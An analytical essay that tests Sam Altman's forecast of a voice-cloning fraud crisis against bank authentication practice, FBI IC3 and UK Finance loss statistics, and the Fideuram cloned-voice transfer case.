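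Banks in the United States were less confident. Many had once advertised with the line "Your voice is your password", but a week after Altman's talk, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* described them as rethinking how far they could rely on biometrics. This does not show that they dropped voice checks.

Two large suppliers have withdrawn. Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for its product, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. ValidSoft, which sells a competing product, also mentions end-of-life announcements for Microsoft's Nuance Gatekeeper. Cloning may not be the reason. Amazon had stopped taking new customers two months before Altman spoke, and Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed poor execution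 and too little investment. Amazon also referred its customers to another voice security company, which suggests it did not think the whole approach was finished. Several companies are still raising money for voice biometrics and deepfake defences, including Modulate, whose $25 million funding round is reported by Singal (2026) in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*.

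### Voice as one signal among several

Defenders of voiceprints reply that, besides the voice, a bank can check whether the call comes from the customer's usual number and device, and whether the request fits their normal behaviour. A thief with a perfect clone would still fail if any of these looked wrong.

This is a good defence of a bank's overall security but a weaker defence of the voiceprint. If clones pass 83% of the time, as the most successful ones did in the Mandarin test, the voice check stops only about one cloned call in six, and the other signals must stop the rest. Those signals may weaken too. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate customers' behaviour.

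The backup method matters as much as the extra signals. Kamel and colleagues point out that when a voice check rejects a genuine customer, banks usually fall back on PINs, security questions or a member of staff. Voiceprints were meant to replace these methods, but a thief who can answer the security questions may still not need a voice clone.

### Selfies, passwords and passkeys

Altman's wider claim was that AI had defeated most authentication methods other than passwords, including selfies. NIST is less strict about faces than voices. It allows face recognition alongside a physical device if the system also checks for fakes. Its latest guidelines add requirements for detecting injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds a fake image directly into the system instead of showing it to the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for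 latest NIST revision*. The American privacy group EPIC told NIST that AI was making both faces and voices easier to fake, and recommended checks on the user's own device. This evidence shows that selfie checks need more protection than before, but it doesn't include an attack success rate that would justify calling them defeated.

Passwords are an odd exception for Altman to single out. The security vendor ThreatDown agrees that AI offers no advantage in cracking strong, random passwords, but a thief can instead use phishing, which means tricking the customer into giving the password to an impostor. A convincing cloned voice could make that easier. NIST classes both passwords and one-time codes as vulnerable to phishing because an impostor can pass either one on to the real site.

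Passkeys avoid this weakness. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key, usually held on a phone or computer, that works only with the web address it belongs to, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. NIST recognises the underlying standard, WebAuthn, as resistant to phishing. Customers often unlock a passkey with their face or fingerprint, but the device itself checks the match, so a distant fraudster with a perfect copy of someone's face would still need that person's device.

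Altman's wider claim is therefore too broad. It fits remote checks of a voice or face, with much better evidence for voices, but not one-time codes or passkeys. However, a passkey confirms only who is logging in, so it offers no protection if a fraudster has persuaded the real customer to make the payment.

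## Has voice cloning caused a fraud crisis?

There is little sign so far of the crisis Altman described most directly, in which thieves use cloned voices to pass banks' security checks. It is harder to tell whether cloned voices are causing a crisis by deceiving people, because almost nobody counts those cases.

Altman predicted a fraud crisis caused by failed security checks. Such failures allow authentication fraud, in which a thief deceives a machine. He also described ransom calls, which are a form of impersonation fraud. These calls deceive a person, so they can succeed even if every security check works.

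Altman did not say what would count as a crisis. It should at least mean that fraud losses rise much faster than they did before and that voice clones account for a substantial share of them. A rise in losses is not enough, because fraud was growing quickly long before voice clones were cheap. A tenth seems a reasonable threshold for that share, though any number is a judgement. Banks might also change how they operate before losses got that high.

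### Losses before and after the forecast

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, victims reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Losses had grown by about 64% in 2021, 49% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 33% in 2024, so the 2025 rise was smaller than in three of the previous four years. Only the last five months of 2025 came after Altman's talk, so the 2026 total will be a better test of his forecast.

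British losses have grown more slowly. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts payment fraud losses at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4% from 2024 but still below the 2021 peak. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports losses of £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. Fraud is getting worse in both countries, but losses have not yet risen suddenly above the earlier trend in either.

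### How much American fraud involved AI

In 2025, IC3 began counting complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Most of that money went to investment scams. The second-largest AI category was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

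| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
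| All types, including others | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The romance and confidence category includes fake family emergencies, in which the caller sounds like a relative in trouble. These scams are the closest match to the ransom calls Altman described. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them, less than 1% of all reported AI-related losses.

These figures cannot show whether AI fraud is growing because no earlier AI count exists to compare them with. They also don't separate voice cloning from other uses of AI. People can mention AI in a complaint because of a chatbot's messages, a fake video or a cloned voice. The FBI describes all three in investment scams but doesn't give separate losses for each.

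The FBI also thinks the count is too low. It contrasts the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, since victims may not notice a good fake, but the gap would be the same if most investment scams used no AI. The count may also include fakes that a person made by hand but the victim blamed on AI.

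Undercounting would have to be extreme to hide a crisis of cloned phone calls in these figures. A cloned voice should be most useful in the four categories below investment in the table. Their AI-related losses total $76 million, or 0.4% of all reported losses, and the true figure would have to be about 27 times higher to reach a tenth. This calculation excludes investment scams that use a celebrity's cloned voice. AI-related fraud as a whole would need much less undercounting to reach a tenth. It has already passed that level, mainly through investment scams, if victims failed to recognise AI in a little over half of the losses where criminals used it.

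### Thefts through telephone banking

The most direct test of Altman's reasoning is fraud in which a thief phones a bank, passes as the customer and moves the money. UK Finance counts this as unauthorised telephone banking fraud. Some large British banks still rely on voice checks, so widespread successful cloning should be visible in the British figures.

Losses instead fell 53%, from £16.7 million in 2024 to £7.9 million in 2025, the lowest on record. They were £29.6 million in 2016. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) lets readers separate the months before Altman spoke from those after.

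| Period | Losses | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | £8.8 million | 1,723 |
| July–December 2024 | £7.9 million | 2,010 |
| January–June 2025 | £3.7 million | 1,314 |
| July–December 2025 | £4.2 million | 1,590 |

The last row is the annual figures minus the half-year figures. UK Finance revised its mobile banking data between the two reports, but its telephone figures for 2024 are the same in both, so the subtraction is probably sound. Losses rose slightly after Altman's talk but were 47% lower than in the same months of 2024. The average loss per case also fell, from about £4,500 in 2024 to £2,700 in 2025, although Altman's main worry was callers moving large sums.

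UK Finance partly credits the fall in losses to voice biometrics, which it calls "an effective prevention tool". It represents the banks that bought the software, so this is not independent evidence. It also points out that fewer people now bank by phone. That probably explains much of the long decline in losses, but telephone banking has lost users steadily since 2020, so this trend is unlikely to explain why losses halved in a single year.

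Even if thieves had stolen all of the £7.9 million with cloned voices, it would be only 0.6% of British payment fraud. The true share must be lower, because the category includes thefts by criminals who used stolen details to convince a human operator. But a thief could use a cloned voice to reset a customer's login and then empty the account through an app, which the bank might record as mobile or internet fraud. However, combined losses across telephone, internet and mobile banking also fell in 2025, by 27% to £104.4 million, even though mobile cases reached a record.

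Criminals frequently get past bank security, often by persuading the customer to help. UK Finance says they trick people into revealing one-time codes, then use the codes to make online purchases or add a stolen card to a digital wallet. Online, phone and mail-order purchases with stolen card details cost £423.5 million in 2025, more than 50 times the losses from telephone banking fraud. In the United States, IC3 received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million. The FBI warns that criminals pose as bank support staff to take over accounts. A voice clone could make such a call more convincing, but the caller doesn't need one to impersonate someone the customer has never met.

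The least reassuring British evidence on authentication comes from Cifas, a non-profit that runs a national fraud database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that Cifas members filed over 220,000 cases between January and June, a record for the first half of a year. Identity fraud rose 9% to nearly 130,000 cases, mostly aimed at bank accounts and cards, while filings for "false identity" fell 35%. Cifas also reports growing concern about AI-enabled impersonation, based on intelligence rather than a count of AI cases. The rise in identity fraud fits Altman's wider worry about identity checks, but it doesn't show that fake voices or faces were responsible.

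### The Fideuram transfers

The clearest example of a voice clone contributing to a very large loss comes from Italy. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the private bank Fideuram, received a fake WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal that interested Intesa, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026).

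The criminals also used AI to recreate the voice of a well-known business lawyer. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts. About €95 million left the bank. Fideuram recovered part of it, but €36 million was still missing when il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) appeared in September. By then Molesini had resigned, citing personal reasons.

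Although the victim was a bank, this was impersonation fraud, because the criminals deceived the chairman rather than a voiceprint system. Better checks on the chairman's identity would not have helped, since he really did give the order to his finance department. Calling Messina on a known number might have prevented the fraud.

How much the cloned voice contributed is unclear, since the written message may account for much of the fraud's success. Still, the €95 million that left Fideuram is more than three times the AI-related losses from business email compromise that IC3 recorded for all of 2025. A few thefts of this size each year would change the totals considerably. The case also took seven months to reach the press, so other companies may have similar losses they haven't disclosed.

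### Is impersonation fraud growing?

British figures suggest that the Fideuram case was not part of a general surge. UK Finance reports that losses to authorised fraud, in which a deceived customer sends the money, rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, but losses fell in the types where a cloned voice should be most useful. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, and losses to other impersonators fell to £36.9 million, both the lowest since 2020. Fraud by fake chief executives cost £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021.

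City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that impersonation losses fell 12%, which fits poorly with its headline. The growth in fraud losses came from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams, all at record levels. Losses to investment scams alone rose 40% to £221.5 million. AI may help criminals write the messages and make the adverts for these scams, but criminals don't need to copy the voice of anyone the victim knows. Some of those losses also come from scams that began earlier, because victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake.

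Losses from impersonation fraud could fall even while criminals attempt more of it, because banks may be stopping more attempts. British banks check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, and they warn customers during a payment. UK Finance says these measures work better when a criminal diverts a payment than when the victim wants to pay the scammer.

The American trend is worse. In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over lost $413 million to government impersonators in 2025, almost double the $208 million lost the year before. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, draws on separate statistics from the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and says that government and business impersonation scams are growing rapidly. It also reports that investment scams were the FTC's largest category, at $7.9 billion. But a scammer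 posing as a tax official doesn't need to imitate a particular person's voice, and only 260 of the 32,424 government impersonation complaints to IC3 mentioned AI.

The latest British figures give more support to Altman's concern. In the first half of 2026, authorised losses rose 22% to £316 million while unauthorised losses fell 2%, according to Business Quarter. Scams that began over telecoms networks accounted for 33% of the authorised losses, up from 29% a year earlier. Those shares imply that losses from telecoms scams rose roughly 40%, from about £75 million to £104 million.

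That is a large increase, but the total includes scams that used ordinary calls and texts, and it is similar to the half-year average for 2022. Banks also could not identify where 24% of losses began in the first half of 2025, so part of the rise may reflect better records. If telecoms losses keep climbing past their 2022 level, the case for a crisis will be stronger.

### Claims that AI is driving the rise

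The consumer group Which? argues that AI has made scams "more sophisticated than ever" and sees the rise in authorised fraud as evidence. It could be right about the scams, but UK Finance's loss figures do not show whether the criminal used AI. The rise could instead come from more fake adverts or from scammers persuading victims to send larger sums.

BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology, give bigger numbers. In a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, they estimate that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025, and they report a 62% increase in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud across UK Finance's members rose only 7%. The two increases could both be right, because attempts don't always succeed, but a company's count of attempts also depends on what its software flags. Neither of the companies'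 figures measures voice cloning, and both companies benefit when banks think the threat is growing.

Their account also weakens the case that there is an authentication crisis. They report that older technical methods, such as malware and remote control of a victim's computer, have declined as criminals turn to manipulating people. They warn that deepfakes can get past identity checks when someone opens an account, but give no figure for how often this happens.

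### Changes at the banks

The largest British change in how banks deal with fraud came before Altman's forecast. Since October 2024, rules have required payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, usually up to £85,000. Banks have also tested a system that uses live signals from mobile networks to spot scams in progress. Both measures address scams in which criminals deceive customers.

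Some American banks have reconsidered how much they rely on biometrics, while some large British banks still use voice checks. UK Finance is now pressing for technology and telecoms companies to do more to prevent fraud and help pay for it, because most authorised fraud begins on their networks.
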